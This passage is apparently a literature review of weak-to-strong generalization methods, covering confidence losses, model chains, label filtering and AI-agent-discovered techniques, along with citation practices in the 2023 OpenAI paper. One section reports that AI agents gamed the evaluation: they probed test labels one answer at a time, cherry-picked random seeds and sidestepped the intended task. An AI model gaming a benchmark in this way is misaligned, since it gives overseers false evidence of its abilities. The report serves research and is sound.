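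With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor were 20 points of accuracy below the ceiling, the student's gain over it would rise from about 5 points to nearly 16. On many datasets, the student almost reached the ceiling.

With the confidence loss, smaller students did slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also helped little or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. In the 2019 image experiments, the dynamic version similarly lowered performance by 0.8 points when all labels were correct.

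As intended, the confidence loss made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer errors. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which means the student copied fewer than half of its supervisor's errors. The choice of when to stop training also mattered less. When the gap between the models was large, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points of PGR with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

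The loss can only preserve disagreements the student already has with the supervisor. This probably explains why it helped so little when the team put the supervisor's answer in the prompt. A student that copies this answer from the start has hard predictions that match the weak labels, so mixing the two changes almost nothing.

The formula was already known, but applying it to a pretrained student with labels from a weaker model appears to be new. The nearest earlier test gave little reason to expect such a large gain. Arazo and colleagues tried their method with a network pretrained on ImageNet on the Clothing1M dataset, where many of the wrong labels are for similar-looking clothes. The method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for the standard loss and 72.2% for the best method at the time. They report that the pretrained network easily fitted the wrong labels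 within one pass through the data, which made right and wrong labels harder to tell apart by their losses.

Earlier work had partly shown the size of the effect. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels are random, about 28% of all labels are still correct, because some random ones are right by chance. If these labels are treated as the supervisor, dynamic weights raised PGR at the end of training from −0.04 to 0.55. That is slightly more than the 2023 rise, but the errors were random, and much of the improvement came from preventing memorisation. No earlier report of a comparable rise with a weaker model's errors has turned up.

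### Later tests and descendants

Later tests of the confidence loss found smaller benefits, but under conditions less favourable to it. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with α = 0.2, a low weight chosen because small batches made the added term unstable. At that weight, the supervisor's label would usually outweigh the student's own prediction. EleutherAI's replication was done at a smaller scale, where the 2023 paper also shows little effect. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of its 21 datasets, which is weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.135). We can infer little from either result about the largest gaps between supervisor and student.

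Somerstep and colleagues found that giving more weight to what a student already knows protects it from the teacher's mistakes but also makes it learn less of the useful things the teacher has to offer. They couldn't change the loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they imitated the effect of the confidence loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model itself. The student became more accurate but learned less of the style that the teacher was supposed to pass on.

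One method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found resembles dynamic bootstrapping. It gives the strong model each example in several differently worded prompts, estimates how reliable the weak label is for that kind of example, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's answers with the weak label. The student trains on the resulting labels, and its predictions then help revise them. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat-preference task.

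The same method brought no clear improvement to a production model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's own preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that better prompting would have brought out stronger preferences. Another of the agents' methods relied heavily on the predictions the strong model made before any training. It transferred to checking mathematics but not to checking code, where those predictions were much less accurate. On complex tasks, models also often assign high confidence to fluent but wrong answers, according to *Trust Functions* (2026).

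## Other earlier methods tried on labels from weak models

The confidence loss produced large gains only on the language tasks. For chess puzzles, the most effective method in the 2023 paper was a chain of models of increasing size, which resembles earlier methods in both distillation and self-training. Burns and colleagues also tried around ten other techniques, mostly from earlier research on noisy labels and robust training, but nearly all failed. Later teams had more success with some of the same ideas, though they often used correct labels or had repeated access to test scores.

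### Chains of models

In a chain, the weak supervisor labels chess puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping, though it is unrelated to the bootstrapping loss of Reed and colleagues. The chain had two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, and each of its three steps used 50,000 new puzzles. Accuracy kept rising as students grew, whereas it levelled off when the supervisor's labels trained them directly. In preliminary tests, however, chains improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

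The team's explanation is that PGR on chess was high for small gaps between models and low for large ones. Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, and three larger models would solve 50%, 60% and 70% after training on correct labels. If each student teaches the next, and each step recovers 40% of the gap between teacher and ceiling, the three students solve 44%, 50% and 58%. If the supervisor teaches the largest model directly and that step recovers 10% of the gap, the model solves only 43%. On the other two task families, PGR stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap widened, so small steps had no advantage of this kind.

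That can't be the whole explanation. Even if every step recovered only 10%, the students in the example would solve 41%, 43% and 46%, so the chain would still beat direct training. A chain should therefore have helped a little on reward modelling, where PGR was about 10%. The likely reason it didn't is that the intermediate models had trained on weak labels. Any errors they copied were ones a pretrained model could learn, so the next student was likely to copy them too.

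Later results also show modest benefits. Somerstep and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate model between weak models and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini lost somewhat less accuracy as a result, but they judged the remaining loss too great. *Trust Functions* used a chain of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of chess puzzles solved with and without a filter that removed doubtful labels.

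| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from the smallest model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |

For the largest student, the chain added 1.0 point without the filter and 4.1 points with it. This fits the idea that chains pass on errors, since the filter removes some errors at each step.

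### Teacher assistants and gradual self-training

Distillation chains usually run in the opposite direction, from large models to small ones. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found that a small network could learn less from a very large teacher than from a medium-sized one. They therefore had the large teacher train a medium-sized "assistant", which then trained the small network.

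| Small student | No teacher | Large teacher | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| Plain network, CIFAR-100 | 41.1% | 44.6% | 44.9% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 65.2% | 66.6% | 67.4% |

The assistant raised accuracy by less than one point in each case. Every figure is the best test accuracy from 120 trials with different settings, so choosing the best trial could account for part of such small differences. On CIFAR-100, a four-layer assistant helped the two-layer student, a six-layer one made no difference, and an eight-layer one hurt it slightly. The best assistants were about halfway between teacher and student in accuracy, not in size.

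These students also trained on correct labels, and they learned from teachers better than themselves. An assistant helps by making a good teacher easier to imitate, whereas a weak-to-strong student gains by not imitating its teacher too closely. The chain in Noisy Student is a closer precedent, because a larger student learned from a smaller teacher and then became the next teacher, but it also used correct labels throughout.

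*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives the clearest account of why steps should be small. It studied tasks in which the inputs change gradually while the models stay the same size. A classifier trained on nearly upright handwritten digits correctly labeled 31.9% of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Retraining it on its own labels for the rotated digits, known as self-training, raised this to 33.0%. Self-training on the intermediate angles in order raised it to 87.9%. Using all the intermediate images at once gave only 38.0%, so the order mattered more than the extra data.

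A classifier can keep up in this way if it separates the classes with some room to spare, called a margin. As long as no input moves further than the margin in one step, a classifier that starts without errors labels all the new inputs correctly. Its successor can then learn a new boundary with the same margin. For a classifier that starts with some errors, Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data:

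new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − *s*) × old loss + lowest achievable loss

Here *s* is the size of the shift as a share of the margin. If each shift is half the margin, the previous model's loss can be multiplied by up to four at each step. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited data. Small steps are therefore safest when the first model is accurate, and a weak supervisor usually isn't.

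The shift between stages must be small for each input. In another test, the intermediate stages mixed upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones. Each stage differed little from the last overall, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as going straight to the target.

In the 2023 chain, the puzzles came from the same distribution at every step and only the models changed, so this theory can't be used to work out how close in size neighbouring models must be. It may still help explain the uneven results. Gradual self-training worked much better with hard labels (83.8% accuracy on rotated digits in one comparison) than with soft ones (44.1%). The 2023 study used hard labels for chess and soft labels for the other tasks.

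Using a series of teachers had partial precedents before 2023. The earlier chains relied on better teachers, correct labels or gradually changing inputs. We found no earlier chain that went from weaker to stronger models without correct labels.

### Methods that limit how closely a student fits its labels

Several standard methods for training on noisy labels brought no improvement in 2023. One was generalised cross-entropy, a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018. It multiplies each label's usual influence on training, 1 − *p*, by *p*<sup>*q*</sup>, where *p* is the probability the student gives the label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *q* = 0.7, the influence of a label with *p* = 0.1 falls from 0.90 to 0.18, while that of a label with *p* = 0.9 barely changes.

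This helps when the student assigns wrong labels a low probability, as it often does with random errors. But once the student has learned a supervisor's systematic error, it assigns the wrong label a high probability, and the label keeps its influence on training.

Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay and dropout, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Neither improved the results significantly. Low-rank updates, which allow fine-tuning to change the weights in only a few directions, didn't help at any rank the team tried. Averaging the weights over training didn't help either.

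Adding random errors to the weak labels made students imitate their supervisors less closely, especially early in training. It did not make the students more accurate, probably because they departed from their supervisors' correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

The team also had students rephrase each input and rewarded them for giving both versions the same answer. The theory of Wei and colleagues depends on this kind of consistency, and Noisy Student used distorted images for a similar purpose. The team tested the method on a selection of the language datasets, and it made no difference. Rephrasing may not have connected enough wrongly labelled examples to correctly labelled ones, or the pretrained students may already have been consistent enough.

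Burns and colleagues suggest that weight decay and similar methods failed because the student models were already bad at imitating weak labels, so preventing imitation had limited value. Such methods could matter more for a student that copies its supervisor easily. The experiments were early and not fully tuned, so better versions of these methods might still work.

### Keeping the most reliable labels

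Another old approach is to discard labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Confidence was usually a good guide to accuracy, but the filter helped only when the weak labels were around 60% accurate. It stopped helping when they were around 70% to 80% accurate, on both language tasks and chess.

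Angluin and Laird's inverse-square rule for random errors suggests why. Under this rule, the value of a set of two-class labels is roughly its size times (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is the share of correct labels. A set of 1,000 labels at 60% accuracy is therefore worth about 40 correct ones, and the most confident 200 are worth more than the full set if their accuracy is above about 72%. At 75% accuracy, the 1,000 labels are worth about 250 correct ones, so using all of them is better than using 200, even if those 200 are all correct. The rule is only a rough guide because weak supervisors' errors aren't random, but the break-even point it gives is about right.

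Filtering also tends to remove hard examples. To measure the effect, the team trained models on correctly labeled training sets of the same size that differed only in difficulty. On the language tasks, including harder examples generally improved accuracy, although examples too hard for a small model could lower its accuracy. On chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before fine-tuning.

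The filter in *Trust Functions* worked better. It is a small network that uses the weak model's internal activations to predict whether that model's answer is right. On chess, about 95% of the labels it kept were correct. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the filtered labels matched students trained on correct labels, within statistical error, in five of eight pairings and did better in one.

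Two features of these experiments limit the comparison with the 2023 findings. First, the filter learned from correct labels, which came from a related dataset for the general-knowledge questions and from the same collection of puzzles for chess. Second, every method trained on the same number of examples, so the unfiltered students used a random selection of the weak labels, not all of them. The results show that the filter chooses good examples, but not that training on those alone works better than training on all the weak labels.

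On chess, the largest student solved 44.1% of puzzles when trained on the weak model's filtered labels and 39.9% when trained on the dataset's answers. Most of this advantage came from the filter's choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the dataset's answers, the student still solved 43.6%.

The filter favoured easier puzzles, which might have explained its success. To check, the researchers trained students on weak labels for randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set. The student with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 22.1% to 24.8%, but the one with 14 billion fell from 38.1% to 35.9%.

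### Relabelling and filtering in open models

In its replication with Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, EleutherAI also tried to improve on the basic method, but most of its attempts failed.

In one experiment, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama 3 learned from the new labels. The reasoning was that the new labels should be better than the supervisor's, so even a copy that imitated them perfectly would be no worse than the first student. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

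EleutherAI also trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations. One was logistic regression, and another gave each example the majority label among its 50 nearest neighbours. The team used them as final classifiers, to relabel the training data, and to remove the 10% of examples where they disagreed most with the weak labels. None of these methods reliably beat ordinary weak-to-strong training, and neither did TopoFilter, an existing nearest-neighbour filter for noisy labels.

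A nearest-neighbour filter mostly removes isolated errors, which students already tend to correct. It keeps a mistake that the supervisor makes on a group of similar examples, because the neighbours have the same wrong label.

The confidence loss was the most promising change, winning on 16 of 21 datasets. If it had no effect, that many wins or more would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The p-values were .135 for its average effect and .079 for its typical effect, neither of which is strong evidence. Together, the three results suggest small gains on most datasets and larger drops on a few.

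EleutherAI concluded that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but that the results may not apply to larger models.

### Methods found by AI agents

Wen and colleagues reported much larger gains in April 2026. They had nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, try to raise PGR with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. On the chat-preference task, human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

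The published account describes five of the agents' methods in detail, and each has older relatives.

| Agents' method | PGR | Closest older idea |
|---|---|---|
| Search for weights that give confident answers and reverse them when the two responses swap places | 0.93 | consistency training and entropy minimisation |
| Estimate the supervisor's error rates and correct its labels | 0.78 | error models for human labellers |
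| Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal features | 0.75 | nearest-neighbour filtering |
| Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first | 0.68 | curriculum learning, which orders examples from easy to hard |
| Soften labels that the student finds hard to learn | 0.62 | label smoothing and loss-based detection of wrong labels |

Models of labellers' errors go back to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. They considered several people labelling the same items when nobody knows the right answers. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, their method estimates how often each person confuses one class with another and how common each class is. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps:

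1. Use the current error rates to calculate how likely each class is for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates and the share of each class.

Suppose two labellers who are each right 80% of the time choose A, and a third chooses B. If the classes are equally common and the third labeller is also right 80% of the time, A has an 80% probability of being correct. If the third labeller is right 95% of the time, that probability falls to 46%, so B is more likely to be correct.

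This method can't be applied directly to a single weak supervisor. Even with two labellers and two classes, there are five unknowns (two error rates for each labeller and the share of one class) but only three independent frequencies in the data, so the data don't determine a unique answer. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore uses a two-labeller fit only as a control.

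The agents' method avoids this problem by using the strong model's own answers as a first estimate of the truth. It also drops the 1979 model's assumption, described in *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015), that a labeller's error rate is the same for every item in a class. The agents let the supervisor's reliability depend on its confidence and on how consistently the strong model answers differently worded prompts. *DC-W2S* (2026), a weak-to-strong method for reasoning about biology, also cites Dawid and Skene's work as a precursor.

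The neighbour-based method is harder to reconcile with earlier results, because two of its four signals closely match classifiers that EleutherAI had tried without success. One measures whether logistic regression can predict a weak label from the strong model's features, and the other measures whether similar examples have the same label. Wen and colleagues call the method "alien" despite this overlap. The agents removed 50% of the examples, compared with EleutherAI's 10%, added two more signals, and worked with a different task and different models. Any of these differences could explain the better result, as could the agents' many chances to adjust the method.

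The easy-first method avoids the main drawback of the 2023 confidence filter, which is that it discards data. The student makes two passes through the half of the data on which the supervisor is most confident, then three passes through all the data at half the learning rate. The lower rate is meant to preserve what the student learned from the more reliable labels.

### Test scores and transfer to other tasks

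The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The final PGR of 0.97 may therefore partly reflect choosing the best of many attempts.

Some agents also exploited the scoring system. One trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR rose. On the mathematics task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

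Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, says the team detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions discouraged such behaviour only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Tests on other tasks provide better evidence that some of the improvement was real. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. The researchers allowed new settings for each task but no changes to the methods.

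The EM method failed to improve the production model Claude Sonnet 4, with a gain of only half a point. That model's weak preferences mattered because a weak preference may be too weak to change the supervisor's label. Suppose the supervisor chooses B and is right on 60% of similar examples. If the strong model gives A a probability of 70%, the combined probability of A is 61%, and the label changes. If the strong model gives A only 52%, the combined probability is 42%, and the label stays the same.

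The team had asked Sonnet 4 to choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first. Anthropic describes the method it transferred as the agents' most effective, but according to the detailed research account, it was the EM method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The failed transfer therefore doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would perform on a production model.

### A limit on relabelling

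In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved that the relabelling Somerstep and colleagues recommended in 2024 is generally inconsistent in a broader version of their model. This means that some error remains however much data there is. They also extended their earlier proof that training directly on weak labels leaves such an error.

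Weak examples in the prompt help the strong model infer which concept the task requires, such as answering like a pirate, but they rarely rule out the other concepts completely. Suppose the strong model initially assigns the pirate style a 5% probability, and each example triples its odds against ordinary English. After five examples, the probability is about 93%, so about 7% of the new labels still have the wrong style. Relabelling more questions with prompts of the same length doesn't reduce that share.

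In this example, longer prompts would soon make the error very small, so the proof doesn't show that relabelling must work badly. But the error can be large if the weak model's mistakes make its examples resemble the wrong concept. An inconsistent method can't reach a perfect result in the long run, though its student could still beat its supervisor.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that would be consistent. It separates the concepts in each model's answers, then matches the strong model's concepts to the weak model's. It takes the content from the strong model and uses the weak model only for the proportions in which the concepts should appear. For the matching to work, the weak model's version of each concept must resemble the strong model's version of it more than it resembles any other concept.

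In a small experiment, Somerstep and colleagues sorted a strong model's answers into clusters, picked the cluster most similar to the weak model's answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on it. The fine-tuned model adopted the intended persona without losing accuracy. Training directly on the weak answers lowered accuracy, while relabelling preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The base model mixed only two personas, one wanted and one unwanted, and the researchers say the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

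## How far the earlier work was cited

Burns and colleagues credited the fields and methods they drew on, but cited few of the earlier experiments that most resemble their own. They named the sources of the confidence loss and several studies of student and teacher models, but did not cite the main work on memorisation, the original paper on co-training, or the experiments in which networks learned from mostly wrong labels. Two of them had written close precursors, which they cited, but they mentioned one of the most relevant only in an appendix.

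### What the 2023 paper credits

The related-work section of the 2023 preprint covers seven areas, from label errors to honesty in language models. Burns and colleagues call their problem a special type of weakly supervised learning, meaning training on unreliable labels, and cite Snorkel as an example. For noisy labels, they cite a 2013 survey by Frénay and Verleysen and a later one by Song and colleagues. They also list three groups of methods: bootstrapping, losses that resist wrong labels, and models of the errors themselves. The one difference they claim from this field is that a weak model's errors depend on the input and are much harder to deal with than uniform random errors.

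"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" makes its second main comparison with work that trains a student on a teacher's labels. The paper says most such work does not study students much more capable than their teachers. It names Furlanello and colleagues and Xie and colleagues as exceptions, with students at least as capable as the teacher, but says those students differed from its own by starting from random weights and having access to correct labels. It adds that its own supervisors are weaker than those in most past work. The point about correct labels is only partly right for Furlanello and colleagues, whose main image students received correct labels only through their teacher.

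Burns and colleagues also compare their problem with debiasing, which tries to correct for biased training data. In most debiasing work, the developer knows what the bias is, such as a model doing worse on a minority group. With a weak supervisor, the developer doesn't know where the errors are, so Burns and colleagues call their setting a particularly difficult version of the problem.

These claims are fairly careful, since the section contrasts the new work with "most" earlier research and doesn't describe the authors as the first to see a student beat its teacher.

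### Credit for each finding

Burns and colleagues credit whole fields in their related-work section. A stricter test is whether they cite the closest earlier result for each finding. The table lists the works they connect with a finding alongside close precedents missing from their reference list.

| 2023 finding or method | Earlier work cited in connection with it | Close precedents not cited |
|---|---|---|
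| Students outperform supervisors | Furlanello and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | Blum and Mitchell |
| The pattern of label errors matters | Frénay and Verleysen's survey | *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* |
| Larger students copy fewer errors | Stanton and colleagues; Furlanello and colleagues | none known |
| Accuracy rises, then falls | none | Arpit and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
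| Confidence loss | Grandvalet and Bengio; Reed and colleagues; Arazo and colleagues; Lee | none for the formula |
| Weak labels improve a pretrained model's features | Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson | none known |
| Chains of models | essays on AI alignment | Kumar and colleagues; Mirzadeh and colleagues |

The 2023 paper gives its best credit to earlier work when it discusses the confidence loss. The main text describes the loss as closely related to the entropy minimisation of Grandvalet and Bengio. Only the appendix connects it to the closest source, Reed and colleagues, whose formula is the same apart from the threshold. The main text cites Reed and colleagues only in its list of methods for noisy labels.

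Burns and colleagues give the least credit to earlier work on the decline in accuracy during training. They contrast this decline with typical machine learning, where overfitting means fitting particular training examples, but cite no study of how such overfitting happens. Elsewhere they cite Co-teaching and DivideMix, two training methods that rely on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones, but not the experiments that established this pattern.

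"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" cites research on noisy labels on only three pages, according to the page numbers in its reference list. These are page 4, in the related-work section, and pages 33 and 36, in appendices on methods. The later appendix on artificial label errors cites none of this work, although researchers in that field had studied the same question for years.

Hendrycks and colleagues showed in 2019 that pretraining protects image networks from random label errors. Burns and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that pretrained models do better on data unlike their training data. They don't mention its experiments with wrong labels, which are more relevant to their own work.

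On chains of models, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" refers to alignment writing rather than machine-learning studies. It calls bootstrapping a long-standing idea in alignment and cites essays by Paul Christiano and Gordon Seidoh Worley on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, along with OpenAI's announcement of its own research programme. The essays propose aligning a slightly superhuman model first and using it to align a smarter one, and the 2023 experiment has the same purpose. The machine-learning studies had other purposes, but they measured what happens when models teach one another in sequence.

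### Authors in common

Pavel Izmailov and Yining Chen are among the ten primary authors of the 2023 paper. Izmailov had co-written the study by Stanton and colleagues on how imperfectly students copy their teachers, and the one on retraining a network's last layer. He was also first author of a 2018 paper on averaging a network's weights during training, one of the techniques that brought no improvement in 2023.

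Chen co-wrote the 2020 theory of self-training with Wei, Shen and Ma. Chen was also first author that year of *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, written with Wei, Ananya Kumar and Ma.

Burns and colleagues cite both of Chen's papers in one sentence of the appendix on the confidence loss, for showing that "self-training can mitigate the bias of the supervisor model", which is close to the central 2023 finding. They mention neither paper in the main results, 25 pages earlier, where they write that it isn't obvious why students should beat their supervisors at all. The theory by Wei and colleagues doesn't cover plain fine-tuning, but saying so in the main text would have given readers a better idea of what was surprising.

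In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Kumar, who had led the work on gradual self-training, for technical discussions, and Hendrycks and Kirichenko for comments on drafts. People who knew parts of the earlier literature well were therefore involved as authors or readers.

### Four reference lists compared

The next table compares reference lists to show whether later papers filled the gaps. It covers 17 earlier works and four lists: those of the 2023 preprint, its 2024 conference version, and the theory papers by Lang and colleagues and Charikar and colleagues. The preprint and the conference version share a column because they cite the same works from this selection. Two of the 17 works have not been discussed so far. Scudder's 1965 paper on adaptive pattern recognition is an early source for self-training, and Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil's *Model Compression* (2006) is an early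 paper on distillation.

| Earlier work | Burns and colleagues | Lang and colleagues | Charikar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scudder, 1965 | no | no | no |
| Angluin and Laird, 1988 | no | no | no |
| Blum and Mitchell, 1998 | no | yes | no |
| Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004 | yes | no | no |
| Buciluă and colleagues, 2006 | no | yes | yes |
| Reed and colleagues, 2014 | yes | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2016 | no | no | no |
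| Arpit and colleagues, 2017 | no | no | no |
| Guan and colleagues, 2017 | no | no | no |
| Ratner and colleagues, 2017 | yes | yes | no |
| Rolnick and colleagues, 2017 | no | no | no |
| Furlanello and colleagues, 2018 | yes | no | yes |
| Xie and colleagues, 2019 | yes | no | yes |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | no | no | no |
| Song and colleagues, 2020 | yes | no | no |
| Wei and colleagues, 2020 | yes, in the appendix | yes | yes |
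| Stanton and colleagues, 2021 | yes | yes | no |

A "yes" means the reference list includes the work itself, not just another paper on the same subject. For example, Charikar and colleagues cite a 2001 paper that proves error bounds for co-training, but still get a "no" for Blum and Mitchell.

The totals don't fairly measure how fully each paper cites earlier work, because the works in the rows were chosen with hindsight, some because they are on the 2023 reference list and others because they are missing from it. A missing reference also doesn't prove that the researchers were unaware of a work, and a paper may cite one survey instead of many individual studies.

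Only the theory by Wei and colleagues appears in all four reference lists. Seven works appear in none of them, and six of those seven concern random label errors or how networks memorise wrong labels. The two theory papers brought back some of the history of co-training and distillation, but not this work on label errors. Participants in the 2024 forum debate compared the results of Rolnick and colleagues with those of the OpenAI paper, which none of the four papers does.

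### What changed in the conference version

Burns and colleagues revised the paper for ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference. They shortened the related-work section and moved it from before the results to after them. They cut the paragraph on debiasing and the comparison with past work on how weak the supervisors are. They kept the description of the work by Furlanello and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, including the point about correct labels.

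The revision added five references, all dated 2023 or 2024, so it still left out the older works missing from the preprint. One of the five is about model collapse, which the team suggests studying in chains of models, and another is about training on easy examples to solve hard ones.

The results section no longer includes the remark that it is not obvious why students should outperform their supervisors, which makes the result sound less new. The word "surprisingly" remains in the discussion of larger students copying fewer errors, where it is easier to defend because no earlier report of that trend is known.

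### How later papers describe the connection

Later researchers disagree about which older field the 2023 work belongs to, and their choice affects which papers count as precedents.

Burns and colleagues treat weak-to-strong learning as a special case of weak supervision. Lang and colleagues reverse this, treating the training of a strong pretrained model on the outputs of simple rules as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization. They also use the new term for correction and coverage, two effects that users of such rules already relied on. Under this definition, the Snorkel classifiers showed weak-to-strong generalization six years before the term existed.

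They also object to treating a model's fixed errors as noise. That objection is a good reason not to apply Angluin and Laird's theorem directly, and it may explain why theorists rarely cite such work. It is a weaker reason to ignore experiments with random errors, which are the natural comparison for errors that a student can learn.

Charikar and colleagues instead connect the 2023 work with distillation. They write that many studies had already observed students outperforming their teachers, and that the most relevant are those in which the student is at least as strong as the teacher. They name two, by Furlanello and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, the same two that Burns and colleagues had singled out. Only one of the papers they cite has label errors in its title, a 2019 paper on how disagreement between networks helps when labels are corrupt. They cite it for its link to their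 own result on disagreement.

Somerstep and colleagues treat the problem as transfer learning, where a model carries knowledge from one setting to another. They cite Blum and Mitchell and also Grandvalet and Bengio, but mainly emphasise how their own setting differs. Weak supervision and self-training methods often benefit from training directly on weak labels. Their setting has only one weak teacher, and the answers don't fall into the well-separated groups that self-training often assumes. These differences support their view that training directly on weak labels has limited value, whereas the other two theory papers explain why it can work.

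### Comments on novelty

According to Lang and colleagues, the observation that a distilled model can outperform its teacher "goes back at least to" Buciluă and colleagues in 2006. They equate this with what Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization, which is too broad if the term requires a student more capable than its teacher. The 2006 paper, as its title suggests, was about replacing a large model with a smaller one, so it is a precedent for a student outperforming its teacher but not for a weak teacher training a strong student.

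In a second remark that could matter more, Lang and colleagues describe a growing practice of training one language model on labels from another, and say that the student often beats its teacher even when the teacher is the less powerful model. They cite ten papers in support, including the OpenAI paper. The other nine date from 2021 to 2023, and neither version of the OpenAI paper cites any of them. The nine include *Want to Reduce Labeling Cost? GPT-3 Can Help* (2021) and *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022).

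These nine papers are promising places to look for a closer precedent because their labels come from language models rather than hand-written rules. But Lang and colleagues cite all ten references for one general statement, without saying which had a teacher weaker than its student. GPT-3 was also among the largest language models of its time, so a student trained on its labels would usually have been smaller. The list makes the verdict on the central finding less certain but doesn't change it.

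Charikar and colleagues call the 2023 result "somewhat surprising", even though they say that many earlier student models had outperformed their teachers. Both can be true if the surprise lies in the size of the gap between the models and in the absence of correct labels. Charikar and colleagues also thank their anonymous reviewers for pointing out references, so peer review added to the account of earlier work in at least one of these papers.

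Somerstep and colleagues question the definition of weak-to-strong generalization. They argue that it has occurred only if the student does better than the same strong model does without weak supervision. They also say that the 2023 paper doesn't make this comparison, which isn't quite right, because Burns and colleagues reported it for chess and tested prompting on some of the language tasks. Their performance gap recovered (PGR) metric does leave the comparison out.

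Their stricter definition would also change which older experiments are relevant. A network with random weights can only guess before training, so almost any student that learned something would pass the test. The test is hard to pass only for pretrained students, so born-again networks and Noisy Student would not be useful comparisons.

### How much the omissions matter

There is evidence that the 2023 paper treated earlier work fairly. Burns and colleagues place their problem within existing fields, cite surveys, and name the sources of the loss that worked best. They expect many methods from those fields to carry over and encourage others to try them. Several of the works they don't cite study random errors, and they explain why a weak model's errors are different. A paper about supervising future AI systems also has limited room for the history of label noise.

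The less favourable reading is that the 2023 paper credits earlier methods more fully than earlier observations. It gives the source of its confidence loss, but doesn't mention that earlier networks had learned correct labels first and wrong ones later. Its main text also doesn't mention that there was already a theory of how students correct their teachers without correct labels.

Both readings are fair, but the omission of Zhu and colleagues matters more to the reader, because their work is the closest precedent for the decline in accuracy during training. Omitting Angluin and Laird matters little, since their theorem doesn't apply to a supervisor with fixed errors. The paper by Zhu and colleagues appeared only seven months before the preprint, which may explain why the preprint doesn't cite it, but the 2024 conference version doesn't cite it either.
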